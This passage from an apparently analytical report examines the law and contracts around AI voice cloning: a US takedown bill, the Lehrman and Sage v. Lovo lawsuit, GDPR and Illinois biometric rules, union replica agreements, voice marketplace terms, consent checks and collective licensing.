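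Cruz objected on speech grounds, questioning whether the bill might cover satire from sites such as The Onion or the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump shares. The bill exempts satire, parody, criticism, news and biographical works, so a court should protect most of what Cruz described. But the dispute may never reach a court, because an online platform would usually have to decide first.

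The bill would require platforms that host users' uploads to remove a replica as soon as feasible after receiving a valid notice. They would also have to remove later uploads that matched the clip's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) warned that the bill would add "another layer of internet censorship" without targeting the real privacy harms of replicas.

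The bill's incentives lend some support to that warning. A platform that removes a parody after a complaint risks very little, but it could owe $25,000 or more if it leaves the parody up and a court finds that the clip was not lawful parody. The bill limits liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably believed the clip was not a replica at all, but not if it reasonably believed the replica was lawful satire. The person who posted the clip could object, but only by sending a statement with a notarised signature, and the platform would then have to wait at least 14 days before restoring it.

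Anyone who knowingly misrepresented a clip in a takedown notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. This penalty should deter careless complaints from large companies, but it would do less to help a teenager whose joke a platform had removed, since she would have to sue to collect.

The takedown rule also gives victims only limited protection. A fingerprint identifies a particular piece of material, so it can catch a second copy of a cloned voice message but not a new message in the same voice. Someone with a zero-shot cloning tool can make a new message in seconds, and the victim would have to send another notice.

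She would at least have a better chance of finding out who was responsible, because the bill lets her ask a court clerk for a subpoena requiring the platform to identify the uploader. This would help against a stranger who clones a voice from a trailer and isn't bound by the union contracts. It would also expose an anonymous satirist, based on a complaint and a sworn statement, before any judge had considered whether the satire was lawful.

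The bill would displace state-law claims over replicas in expressive works, except those under laws that existed on 2 January 2025. AB 1836, which took effect the day before, would survive, as would Tennessee's law and the older New York rules. New York's amendment of December 2025 might not, at least for films and recordings. States could still pass new laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas. A single national rule would spare film companies from checking fifty sets of laws, but it would also stop states from experimenting with rules for expressive works while the technology is changing quickly.

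### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors who worked for Lovo, an AI voice company, without knowing it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), they found the jobs in 2019 and 2020 through Fiverr, a website for freelance work, and the people who hired them later turned out to be Lovo employees. Lehrman said his client had described the recordings as material for academic research, and Sage said hers had asked for test scripts for radio advertisements. Together they earned about $1,600.

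Lehrman and Sage alleged that Lovo used recordings of their voices to make clones and sold the clones to subscribers under invented names. They discovered the cloning in 2023 when they heard what sounded like Lehrman's voice on a podcast about AI and the entertainment industry. They sued the following year, seeking to represent other people whose voices Lovo had used. Lovo claimed to have built its software with thousands of voices (Tushnet, 2025, *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*).

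Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) reports that the complaint contained 16 claims. Lovo asked the judge, J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan, to dismiss them. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy, so Oetken's ruling of 10 July 2025 did not find that Lovo had done anything wrong.

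| Claim | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived |
| New York publicity rights | Survived |
| New York consumer protection | Survived |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed |
| Copyright in the clones' output | Dismissed |
| Copyright infringement through training | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Copyright in Sage's original recordings, as used in promotion | Survived |

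The contract claim survived because the messages on Fiverr and the site's terms supported the allegation that Lovo had gone beyond what the actors agreed to, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025). Neither actor had signed anything as detailed as a union rider. Asking what the recordings were for, and getting the answers in writing, may prove to be the most useful thing they did.

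The contract claim would have failed if Lovo had copied audiobooks from the web instead of hiring the narrators. The New York publicity claim would still have been available, because it does not depend on how a company got the voice. People in other states can bring such a claim only if their own state has a similar law or they have a sufficient connection with New York.

The copyright ruling distinguished a recording from the voice in it. US copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds but allows other people to imitate them in a new recording. A clone that speaks new sentences produces new sounds, so the actors could not use copyright to stop it, however closely it resembled their voices. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) treats the case as confirming that copyright does not protect the attributes of a voice.

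Training is different because it usually involves copying the original recordings. Oetken found that the complaint did not adequately explain how Lovo's training had infringed copyright, but he let the actors amend it. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that training on someone's voice is lawful. Even a favourable ruling would help only people who own the copyright in their recordings.

No final judgment, settlement or further ruling on the training claims appears to be public. The case has so far established that actors like Lehrman and Sage can pursue a voice company under state law, but not how much they would recover or whether a court would order the company to delete a model.

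A German case reached an award sooner. In August 2025 a regional court in Berlin ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, for using an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in two videos. The court relied on the general right of personality, which in Germany protects a person's voice, name and image. As in *Midler*, much of the public would recognize the claimant's voice at once.

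### When a recording is personal data

Data protection law can help people whose voices nobody would recognise. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the European Union and in nearly the same form in the UK, covers any information relating to an identifiable living person. A recorded call to a bank qualifies because the bank knows whose account the caller was asking about. An unlabelled clip may also qualify if someone could reasonably work out who is speaking.

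Biometric data is a narrower category. The GDPR defines it as data that is produced by technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. The list of numbers that a speaker encoder computes from a voice recording may qualify, because software can use it to tell whether two clips come from the same person. An ordinary recording does not qualify merely because it contains a voice.

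The strictest rules apply only when a company processes biometric data for the purpose of identifying someone, and the company then usually needs that person's explicit consent. A bank that checks callers' identities by voice clearly has that purpose. A cloning service can argue that its purpose is to imitate the speaker, not to identify her, even if it computes much the same numbers from her voice. That argument follows the wording of the regulation, but it would oddly put cloning under looser rules than identity checks, even though cloning may do the speaker more harm.

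A company that processes ordinary personal data still needs a legal basis, and consent is only one option. If it relies on consent, the person must have given it freely for a specific purpose and be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. A caller who hears that the bank records calls "for training purposes" has probably agreed, at most, to let it train its staff. The bank could not treat that as consent to train a speech model.

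It might instead claim a "legitimate interest" in developing the model, which requires it to weigh its own interests against the caller's. She can object, but only if she knows about the training. This is the main way the GDPR is weaker than the Ethovox agreement, which required written consent before anyone's recordings could enter the model.

The GDPR is stronger on erasure. A person can demand that a company erase her data if she withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it, or if the company processed the data unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond. It may refuse if, for example, it needs the data to defend a legal claim.

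Erasing the recordings is straightforward, but the right to erasure extends to a trained model only if the model itself contains personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. It gave a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic her voice as an example of a model that is not anonymous.

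A narrator in Paris could therefore have a good case for making a company delete her replica after she withdrew her consent. The 2026 film contract appears to offer actors less, since a producer can keep an actor's replica indefinitely. But if the narrator had licensed her replica for a fixed term, the company might rely on the contract as its legal basis and keep the replica until the term ended.

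For a base model trained on thousands of people's voices, the Board left regulators to decide case by case. They can order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully, or choose a much less drastic measure, such as a small fine or an order to change its practices. No European court appears to have ruled on whether one speaker's erasure request can force a developer to retrain a speech model.

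Americans have fewer rights of this kind. Sharma and colleagues note that California's consumer privacy law covers voice recordings and lets people ask companies to delete them or stop selling them. Federal regulators have also acted in particular cases. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long, and the settlement barred it from using data it should have deleted when improving its products.

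### Voiceprints in Illinois

Of the US biometric laws, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 gives voice companies the most reason to worry, because people can sue companies that violate it. The identifiers it protects include voiceprints. Before collecting a voiceprint, a private company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. The company may not sell the voiceprint, and must destroy it once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

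The act does not define a voiceprint, and a plain recording probably isn't one. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corp.* (2022), a customer sued over software that took spoken drive-through orders. A federal judge let the case continue because the software might have measured features of his voice, such as its pitch, and not merely recorded his words. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), which concerned faces, a federal appeals court held that the act covers only data that a company could use to identify someone.

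These rulings do not clearly cover zero-shot cloning. A system that turns a sample into a numerical summary of the speaker's voice has arguably made a voiceprint, and Kato's experiments with Japanese actors show that such summaries can often identify people. The service might reply that it cannot identify anyone because it has no names to attach to the summaries. If the act applies, the service needs a release from the person in the sample, who may not be the customer who uploaded it.

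The developer of a base model has a better defence if training never computes a separate summary of each speaker. It could also argue that it did nothing in Illinois, since the act generally applies only to conduct mainly in the state. No appeals court appears to have decided how the act applies to speech models.

A person can recover damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving that she lost any money. If a developer negligently took voiceprints from 10,000 people in Illinois, it could owe them $10 million. Each person's $1,000 would be about seven times what a performer with four hours of recordings in the Ethovox example would earn from $1 million of revenue.

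A developer can avoid all this by collecting a written or electronic signature. The act doesn't require developers to pay for the voiceprint or describe the roles in which a replica might appear. A clear release for "creating and operating synthetic voices" might satisfy Illinois law but would probably be too vague for SAG-AFTRA. The law gives developers a strong reason to ask for consent, but it does little to help people decide what to ask for in return.

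### Equity and data-access requests

The British performers' union Equity has tried to use data law to gain bargaining power. English law has no general right of publicity, so an actor who objects to a clone of her voice may have to prove that it misled the public about her endorsement. It is simpler for her to start with a subject access request under the UK GDPR, which requires an organisation to tell her whether it holds her personal data, give her a copy and explain what it uses the data for.

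Digital Watch's *UK actors' union demands rights as AI uses performers' likenesses without consent* reports that in autumn 2025 Equity's general secretary, Paul Fleming, threatened to coordinate such requests on a mass scale to technology and entertainment companies that used members' voices or images without consent. An organisation normally has one month to answer and can't usually charge a fee. A company can easily handle one actor's request, but ten thousand could occupy its legal department for months, and it might prefer to negotiate.

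Access requests also help because a person cannot hear her own recordings in a base model. A developer that has audiobooks labelled with the narrators' names should be able to tell a narrator that hers is among them. A developer that scraped unlabelled clips may reply that it can't tell whose voices it has. The narrator could send a sample, but the developer would then have to run voice-matching software on its whole collection. Doing so is itself biometric processing, and Kato found that the software makes mistakes.

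UK law requires only a reasonable and proportionate search, and an organisation may refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded". Companies might use that exception against people who clearly want leverage rather than information, such as those who offer to withdraw their requests in exchange for a deal. Equity's members would have a good answer if each of them really wanted to know what a company held, as most of them probably would.

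Equity combined this threat with pressure on producers. In December 2025 it asked members who had worked under its film and television agreements whether they would refuse digital scanning on set. Screen Daily reported that 75% of the 7,746 eligible performers voted, and 99% of those said they would refuse. The ballot was only indicative. Members would have needed a second, statutory ballot before they could lawfully take industrial action, according to the trade publication IBC.

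Equity was then negotiating with Pact, the trade body for most British film and television producers. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 film deal gave Equity a benchmark, and Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* quotes the union as saying it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections". *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reported on 17 November 2026 that the union had secured collective AI protections for film and television. Equity called them the first of their kind in the UK, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*.

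Equity's members still have the same right as the bank's customer to ask a speech company outside that agreement about their data, and their union can help thousands of them ask at once.

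## Whether speech-AI services could adopt the union terms

A narrator can use a data-access request to find out whether a speech company holds her recordings, but the request does not set a price for them or give her a say in their next use. The union contracts do both for performers, and any speech company could copy their clauses into its own terms. Wider adoption would depend on whether companies have a reason to use the terms and whether they know whose voices they are using.

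### Precedents, patterns and templates

A union contract is not a binding precedent for companies that have not signed it. They do not have to follow it the way American trial courts must follow the rulings of the appeals court above them. Arbitrators' rulings generally do not bind other arbitrators either, who may still find them persuasive.

The Replica and Ethovox agreements are meant to rule out even that softer influence, since both include a statement that they are "non-citable and non-precedential". If the union and a game studio went to arbitration over whether a replica was identifiable, the union would not be supposed to rely on the definition in the Replica agreement. The wording also protects the union. Under SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Ethovox, performers consent to training once, for the life of the model, and a larger company would want to cite that concession. A company that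 never signed the agreement could still mention it in negotiations, but an arbitrator would probably give it little weight.

A bargaining pattern has no legal force, but it matters in practice because a union that wins a term from one employer can ask the next for the same, hoping that each signature makes refusal harder to defend. SAG-AFTRA plainly wanted its Replica contract to help set such a pattern. In answers quoted by Game Developer, it called the contract "an important step toward setting fair terms". By October 2024 it was telling members that every union contract involving AI required informed consent, fair pay and control over the use of their voices.

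| Term in the Replica agreement | Where it recurs |
|---|---|
| Consent for each licensed project | Narrativ, for each advertisement; film and games, with exceptions for series and franchises |
| One session fee for 300 lines | 2025 IMA, for scripted dialogue |
| Consent and a minimum fee for old recordings | Ethovox |
| Buyers take over duties to performers | Ethovox, 2025 advertising, 2026 film and television |
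| Secure storage | Ethovox, 2025 advertising, 2026 film and television |
| Deletion when permission ends | Narrativ, 2025 advertising |
| Three-year limit on training | None of the later agreements discussed here |

Replica's contract did not necessarily cause any of this. The film contract already had consent rules when the parties finalised the Replica text, and a union that negotiates every agreement is likely to keep asking for the same things. A later agreement can also repeat a right with weaker enforcement. Under SAG-AFTRA's replica terms for record companies, an arbitrator can order a company to stop distributing a track. But the artist's damages cannot exceed the company's net revenue from the track, so the company would owe no damages if it lost money.

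Speech-AI services would also need a reason to adopt the union terms. Film studios negotiate because their actors can strike, but a developer that trains on public recordings does not need performers to keep working. Replica, Ethovox and Narrativ presumably signed because they wanted union performers and the good reputation that came with hiring them. A company that wants neither has much less reason to sign.

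Others can also use an agreement as a drafting model, copying its wording because it is useful. Lawyers can borrow a good definition despite a non-citable clause, and California's legislature borrowed from the film contract in this way. NAVA publishes an AI rider that performers can attach to any contract. BRAVA, which trains voice actors in Britain, reports that its larger US agents now consistently refer to that rider in negotiations. The speech company BeyondWords offers a free contract for voice clones, with royalties based on use and a choice of the sectors in which the clone may be used.

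Some templates are stricter than the union's own contracts. Voice Crafters, a voice-over company, requires written consent for each project and payment for as long as the voice is in use, and it treats general consent as invalid. NAVA's *fAIr Voices* pledge for companies covers consent to training as well as to replicas, while the 2023 film contract did not cover consent to training. But a client can decline to sign any of these documents, and a performer who needs the job may then work without them.

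### What voice actors report about their contracts

Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, interviewed 20 professional voice actors in the United States for about an hour each. The participants had between four and twenty years' experience, and very few had support from a union or a lawyer. Their accounts suggest that well-worded terms often fail because they never reach the people they are meant to protect or restrain.

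One audiobook narrator found that a clause letting the publisher replicate their voice was in an exhibit only the publisher had signed. Another actor had secured a "No-AI" clause for a video game, but the developers never saw it and synthesised the voice. The union's requirement for a separate signature would have helped the narrator but not the game actor, who needed the studio to pass the restriction on to its staff.

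A third participant had recorded the original male voice of a large technology company's assistant. He received a single session fee and a yearly payment for not working for competitors. His contract covered any technology "now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He learned from his daughter and a friend that the company had rented out his voice, which appeared in commercials, explainer videos and a game's chatbot without further pay to him. Under Replica's terms, each of those customers would have needed a new licence and his consent.

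Auditions worried the participants most, because actors send recordings to strangers before anyone has signed anything. The study lists five people who heard their auditions in released work. Many actors rely on informal warning signs, such as a client who asks for an unusually long sample. Some had tried inserting beeps into their recordings, but most rejected the idea because it might keep them from getting the job.

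The interviews are better evidence of how contracts fail than of how often they fail. All the participants worked in the US, and nobody checked their accounts against the companies' files. The study's table of 16 incidents lists some cases twice and mixes things that happened with things participants feared. For instance, one actor is listed as having discovered her voice in a commercial, but according to the study's text, the commercial only sounded like her.

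The V.O.I.C.E. study, by Sharma and colleagues, had a broader base of 569 incidents and 1,067 reports. The researchers chose the incidents from 734 possible cases in four databases and gathered the reports in six weeks from 187 people: 96 voice actors, 71 members of the general public and 20 public figures such as podcasters and political staff. Two researchers sorted the material into 82 specific risks. They agreed well when they coded the same samples independently, scoring 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

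Misuse of recordings for training and loss of work to synthetic voices appeared only among voice actors and celebrities. One well-known game actor reported that a company had cloned her voice for "pick-ups", the corrected lines that actors normally return to record. She had started legal proceedings. Under the 2025 IMA, the company would have needed her consent for those lines and owed her at least a session fee.

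Celebrities could use lawyers to fight a clone of their voice, while one voice actor deleted her social media account after her cloned voice drew online harassment. The researchers recruited voice actors with the help of NAVA, so people already concerned about cloning may have been more likely to take part. Participants could also report incidents they only suspected. The study therefore cannot show how common each harm is, as its authors acknowledge.

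### Narrativ and the open marketplaces

Narrativ, an online marketplace for audio advertisements, reached its agreement with the union in August 2024. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Deal Allows Members to Safely License Digital Voice Replicas for Audio Ads*, a performer sets her price at or above the minimum in the union's audio commercials contract. An advertiser that wants to use her replica must identify the product and send her the draft advertisement. She can accept, refuse or ask for more money, and every job adds to her health and retirement contributions.

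Showing the performer the script largely solves the problem of vague descriptions, because she can see exactly what her replica will say. This is practical for a thirty-second commercial of about 75 words. Few people would read a 90,000-word novel before approving it, and a chatbot has no script to read.

Performers can also rule out categories of advertising when they join Narrativ. If a performer leaves, Narrativ must delete both her replica and the recordings used to create it, according to SAG-AFTRA. Deleting the recordings closes a gap that the advertising contract's deletion rule may leave for zero-shot cloning.

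ElevenLabs runs a much more open service where users share models of their own voices for other customers to use. Under ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), a contributor gives permission once and does not approve each customer or script. She can turn on a filter that checks whether requests contain prohibited kinds of text, but the company does not guarantee that the filter will work. If she turns it on after sharing her voice, it applies only to people who add the voice from then on.

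Her pay depends on how many characters of text customers generate, what kind of subscription they have and how much notice she gives before withdrawing. She earns nothing when non-paying customers use her voice. For conversational agents, ElevenLabs caps her rate at one cent a minute, or 60 cents an hour.

How the capped rate compares with the 2025 IMA's minimum of about $8,767 for real-time generation depends on the size of the audience. A contributor would need about 14,600 hours of conversation to earn that much. If 100,000 players each talked to her character for nine minutes, she would earn more than the minimum, and she would keep earning afterwards. In a small game she might earn a few dollars, whereas she would receive the union minimum whether or not anyone played.

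When a contributor withdraws her voice, customers who have already added it can continue to use it for a notice period that she has chosen. A longer period may bring a higher rate. She can lengthen the period later but not shorten it, so someone who accepts a long one for the extra money is bound by it even if she soon objects to how her voice is used. Customers can also keep using speech they have already generated, much as they could under the Replica agreement. ACE Studio's *Voice Library Addendum* is harsher, with 180 days' notice and free use of the voice by anyone, including businesses.

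The training terms differ most from the union's. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, give the company a perpetual, irrevocable and unpaid licence to use users' recordings to improve its services and develop new ones. The company promises not to sell a user's voice "on a standalone basis" without permission. Users can opt out of training through an account menu, but this does not affect what the company has already done with their recordings. Ethovox had to ask performers before training and share its revenue with them, whereas ElevenLabs may train on a user's recordings without a separate agreement until the user objects.

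ElevenLabs does not let Illinois residents contribute voices. It gives no reason in the addendum, but the state's biometric privacy law is the obvious explanation. A strict consent law can therefore lead a company to exclude people instead of offering them better terms.

ElevenLabs negotiates more carefully over famous voices. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* describes a separate service in which the company acts as the intermediary between businesses and verified performers and rights owners. Stan Lee's voice was added in May, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices*. ElevenLabs can evidently run a service in which rights holders deal with each business. It has less reason to do this for an unknown narrator, whom a customer could replace with another voice on the same page.

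ACX, Audible's marketplace for audiobook production, comes closer to the union model. Narrators audition with a replica for particular books, then correct its pacing and pronunciation. Publishers Weekly's *ACX Testing AI Program to Replicate Narrators' Voices* (2024) reported that narrators could earn only a share of royalties when the test began. ACX's *Now in Beta* later offered them a choice of royalties, a rate per hour of finished audio, or a mix of the two. It also promises that Audible will not use a replica for other content without the narrator's approval. That promise does not clearly cover training on the recordings used to make the replica, and one PRAC3 participant worried that Amazon, which owns Audible, might reuse recordings sent to ACX in its own products.

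Narrators earn a lower royalty when a replica reads the book than when they read it themselves. According to ACX's *Voice Replica Help for Rights Holders*, the narrator receives 10% or 12.5%, depending on the royalty scheme, and the author or publisher receives three times as much. An ordinary ACX royalty share has traditionally split royalties equally between them. The replica rate is lower because there is less work, contrary to the union's principle that a replica's speech should cost as much as a performer's.

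The cancellation rules also favour the rights holder, who can withdraw up to seven days after receiving the finished audiobook. The narrator can withdraw only within seven days of the offer being accepted, according to ACX's *Voice Replica Help*. She could therefore lose the contract after editing a whole book and receive no session fee.

### Checking who gave consent

A union employer knows whose voice it is using because it hired the performer, but an online service receives a file and has to decide whether the person who uploaded it had permission. The simplest method is to have the user tick a box declaring that the speaker agreed. This gives the service a record to point to later, but someone willing to clone a stranger's voice without permission would probably also lie about having it.

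*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger check, which PatientDesk AI uses for the fine-tuned replicas in its Turkish speech service. The speaker has 15 minutes to read aloud a sentence chosen at random from about three million. Speech-recognition software checks the words, and a speaker encoder compares the voice with the one in the uploaded recordings. PatientDesk asks for separate consent to this comparison, does not store the numerical summaries of the voice, and deletes the uploads seven days after training.

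The developers tested the comparison on 13 consenting speakers. At the chosen threshold, it accepted 0.45% of 2,460 pairs of recordings from different people, or about 11 false matches. It rejected 0.5% of 84 pairs from the same person, which is less than half of one pair, so the test was too small to show how often the system would turn away a genuine speaker. The report also gives no separate result for relatives or skilled impressionists, who would be harder to tell apart than random strangers.

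An attacker might try to pass the check by having a voice clone read the sentence. PatientDesk's service blocks the generation of any sentence that is waiting to be read, but another company's software would not have a list of those sentences, so a clone made with it might pass. The report does not include a test of this.

The larger gap is in PatientDesk's zero-shot service, which needs only 3 to 30 seconds of speech and relies entirely on the user's declaration. In tests with four speakers, its clones scored 0.66 for similarity to the real voice, compared with 0.77 for the fine-tuned ones. The check therefore covers only the fine-tuned clones, which are closer imitations but harder to make. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to add live checks. They also acknowledge that the service does not watermark its audio and has no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring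 consent.

Even a perfect match would prove only that the right person spoke. Lehrman and Sage, the actors who sued Lovo, believed they were recording for research and radio tests. A dishonest client could have slipped the random sentence into their scripts and passed the check with their real voices. A better sentence would describe the permission itself, for example by naming the company and the project for which it may build a model of the speaker's voice, so that the speaker would hear what she was agreeing to.

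### A narrator, a contributor and a podcaster

The union terms depend on someone to tell the speaker how their voice will be used, someone to negotiate, a way to count uses, and someone to enforce the agreement. The table shows how these requirements apply to three people whose voices a speech company might use.

| | Hired narrator | Marketplace contributor | Podcaster in scraped data |
|---|---|---|---|
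| Who gives notice | The company, before recording | The platform, in its standard terms | Probably nobody |
| Who bargains | A union, an agent or the narrator | Nobody | Nobody |
| How use is counted | Hours in the model or lines generated | Characters or minutes, by the platform | Hours in the data, if anyone can identify her |
| Who enforces | The union, or the narrator alone | The contributor alone | The podcaster or a regulator, once one of them finds out |

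A company with no union agreement could still give the narrator nearly everything in the Ethovox agreement. That contract treats her pay as wages, with taxes withheld, and makes the company cover any liability she faces from its use of her recordings. Its terms become part of her individual contract, and she cannot waive them. It also preserves her other legal rights. The company could not copy the clauses that give the union a role, such as auditing the accounts and approving a buyer. It could appoint an independent auditor instead, but few companies would let an outsider they had not bargained with block a sale.

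Some narrators would not want to work under the union agreement itself, because joining the union would restrict their non-union jobs. Ethovox may employ only performers who belong to SAG-AFTRA or apply to join on the thirtieth day after they first work for it. A non-union contract that copied the agreement's terms would suit these narrators better, but it would still have to say plainly what the recordings were for. The V.O.I.C.E. study includes the case of Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice actor who alleges that ScotRail's AI train announcements used her voice without proper consent.

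Use of a marketplace contributor's voice is easy to count. ElevenLabs already measures it by characters, minutes and type of customer, which is more than most game studios would know about the use of a replica. Without any new research, the company could send the contributor a statement showing which industries used her voice, let her block some of them and guarantee her a minimum rate.

She cannot make the company do it. ElevenLabs can change its terms with immediate effect, treats continued use as acceptance and may end her rewards at its discretion. Unless she opts out within 30 days, she must take most disputes to individual arbitration and cannot join a class action. If the platform underpaid 5,000 people by $40 each, it would owe $200,000, but hardly any of them would bring a case to recover $40. A union can pursue the whole sum in a single claim if the contract permits it. Contributors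 would need a similar organization, but ElevenLabs specifies that they are not its employees.

Almost none of the union terms would work for a podcaster whose voice is used as training data. The developers of Alania-2 started with 9,216 hours of Turkish YouTube audio, distributed under Creative Commons terms, and kept 1,772 hours for training. Software sorted that speech into 19,969 groups that each appeared to contain one speaker. A developer might be able to write to the channels that uploaded the videos, but a channel's owner may not know how to reach a guest from six years ago. The uploader's copyright licence also doesn't establish that the guest consented to the use of their voice.

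The average group contributed about five minutes. If such a model earned $1 million and its developer applied the Ethovox formula, each speaker would receive about $1.80. Finding and paying each speaker would cost more than that.

### Licensing voices collectively

Music licensing is the most encouraging comparison. A radio station pays a collecting society such as ASCAP or BMI for a blanket licence covering the society's whole catalogue, and the society divides the money among its members, so the station doesn't have to negotiate with every songwriter. A similar body for voices could license speech developers, audit their accounts and offer its members a few standard choices, such as allowing training but not replicas. It would bargain for the marketplace contributor and the podcaster and enforce their terms.

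The society would need a registry. Listing sources, such as podcast feeds, video channels and audiobook titles, would be simpler than listing people by voiceprint. It would also avoid the mistakes that matching software makes and the danger of a stolen collection of voiceprints. Before training, a developer could compare the list with its record of where it got each file. This would cover a podcaster who owns her feed, but not her guests or the callers on a bank's helpline.

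Some countries cover people who never register by using extended collective licensing, which began in the Nordic countries. A society that represents many rights holders in a field can also license the work of non-members, who can claim payment or opt out. Broadcasters have used such licences for old programmes whose contributors are hard to trace. For voices, this would replace consent with a right to object, which is a serious loss. It might be acceptable for base models that don't reproduce any particular person's voice, if the alternative is training with no notice or payment. But a society should not be able to license a replica of someone who has never heard of it.

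Small payments are less of an obstacle than they seem. Contributions to speech data are probably very uneven, and the people with the most at stake often have the most hours in the dataset. A podcaster with 300 hours in a 100,000-hour dataset would earn $108 for each $1 million of revenue under the Ethovox formula, or $10,800 from a model that earned $100 million. The society could pay people like her individually and put the smaller sums into a common fund. In the V.O.I.C.E. study, Sharma and colleagues similarly propose that voice companies pay a share of revenue towards tracing synthetic audio and helping people harmed by it. Such a fund would give some protection to people who received no individual payment, such as helpline callers.

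Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to charge for. Nobody counts how often people run them on their own computers, so neither a per-line fee nor a share of revenue would cover much of their use. A society could instead charge the developer when it trains or releases the model. Many European countries charge a comparable levy on blank media and devices because they cannot count the copies people make at home. But such a levy is collected from sellers, and a student who releases a model for free has no sales to collect it on.

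Paying the people whose voices were used is harder still when a model is trained on another model's speech. Synthetic speech made up about 90% of Alania-2's training audio, and most of it was generated by a larger model, VoxCPM2. Under a formula that counts hours of human recordings, the people whose voices trained VoxCPM2 would receive nothing for Alania-2, even though it learned mainly from VoxCPM2's output. A licence could treat training on a model's output as another use of that model and require a further payment. The original model's developer would then have to impose that condition on every customer and detect violations.

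In the United States, employees may bargain as a group because labour law exempts them from the ban on price-fixing, but freelancers generally may not agree on a price because competition law treats them as independent businesses. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against private lawyers who had jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city of Washington raised their fees. If 5,000 marketplace contributors removed their voices until the platform paid two cents a minute, they could also be accused of price-fixing.

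The limits are not absolute. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), the Court declined to treat blanket music licences as automatically illegal, partly because negotiating for thousands of songs one at a time was impractical. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that jockeys in Puerto Rico could act together over their pay even if they were independent contractors. That year, the European Commission also issued guidelines allowing some self-employed people to bargain collectively. The jockeys' case and the guidelines concern payment for work, but a platform could argue that someone who uploads a voice model once and then collects royalties is licensing property.

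A speech company could avoid the question by employing its contributors, as Ethovox agreed to do, but a marketplace with thousands of occasional users is unlikely to want to employ them all. A voice society would face less legal risk if it offered a blanket licence and left its members free to make their own deals. It could then negotiate, keep accounts and sue over unpaid fees. It probably could not organise a boycott, so it could not put pressure on companies as film actors did on the studios in 2023.
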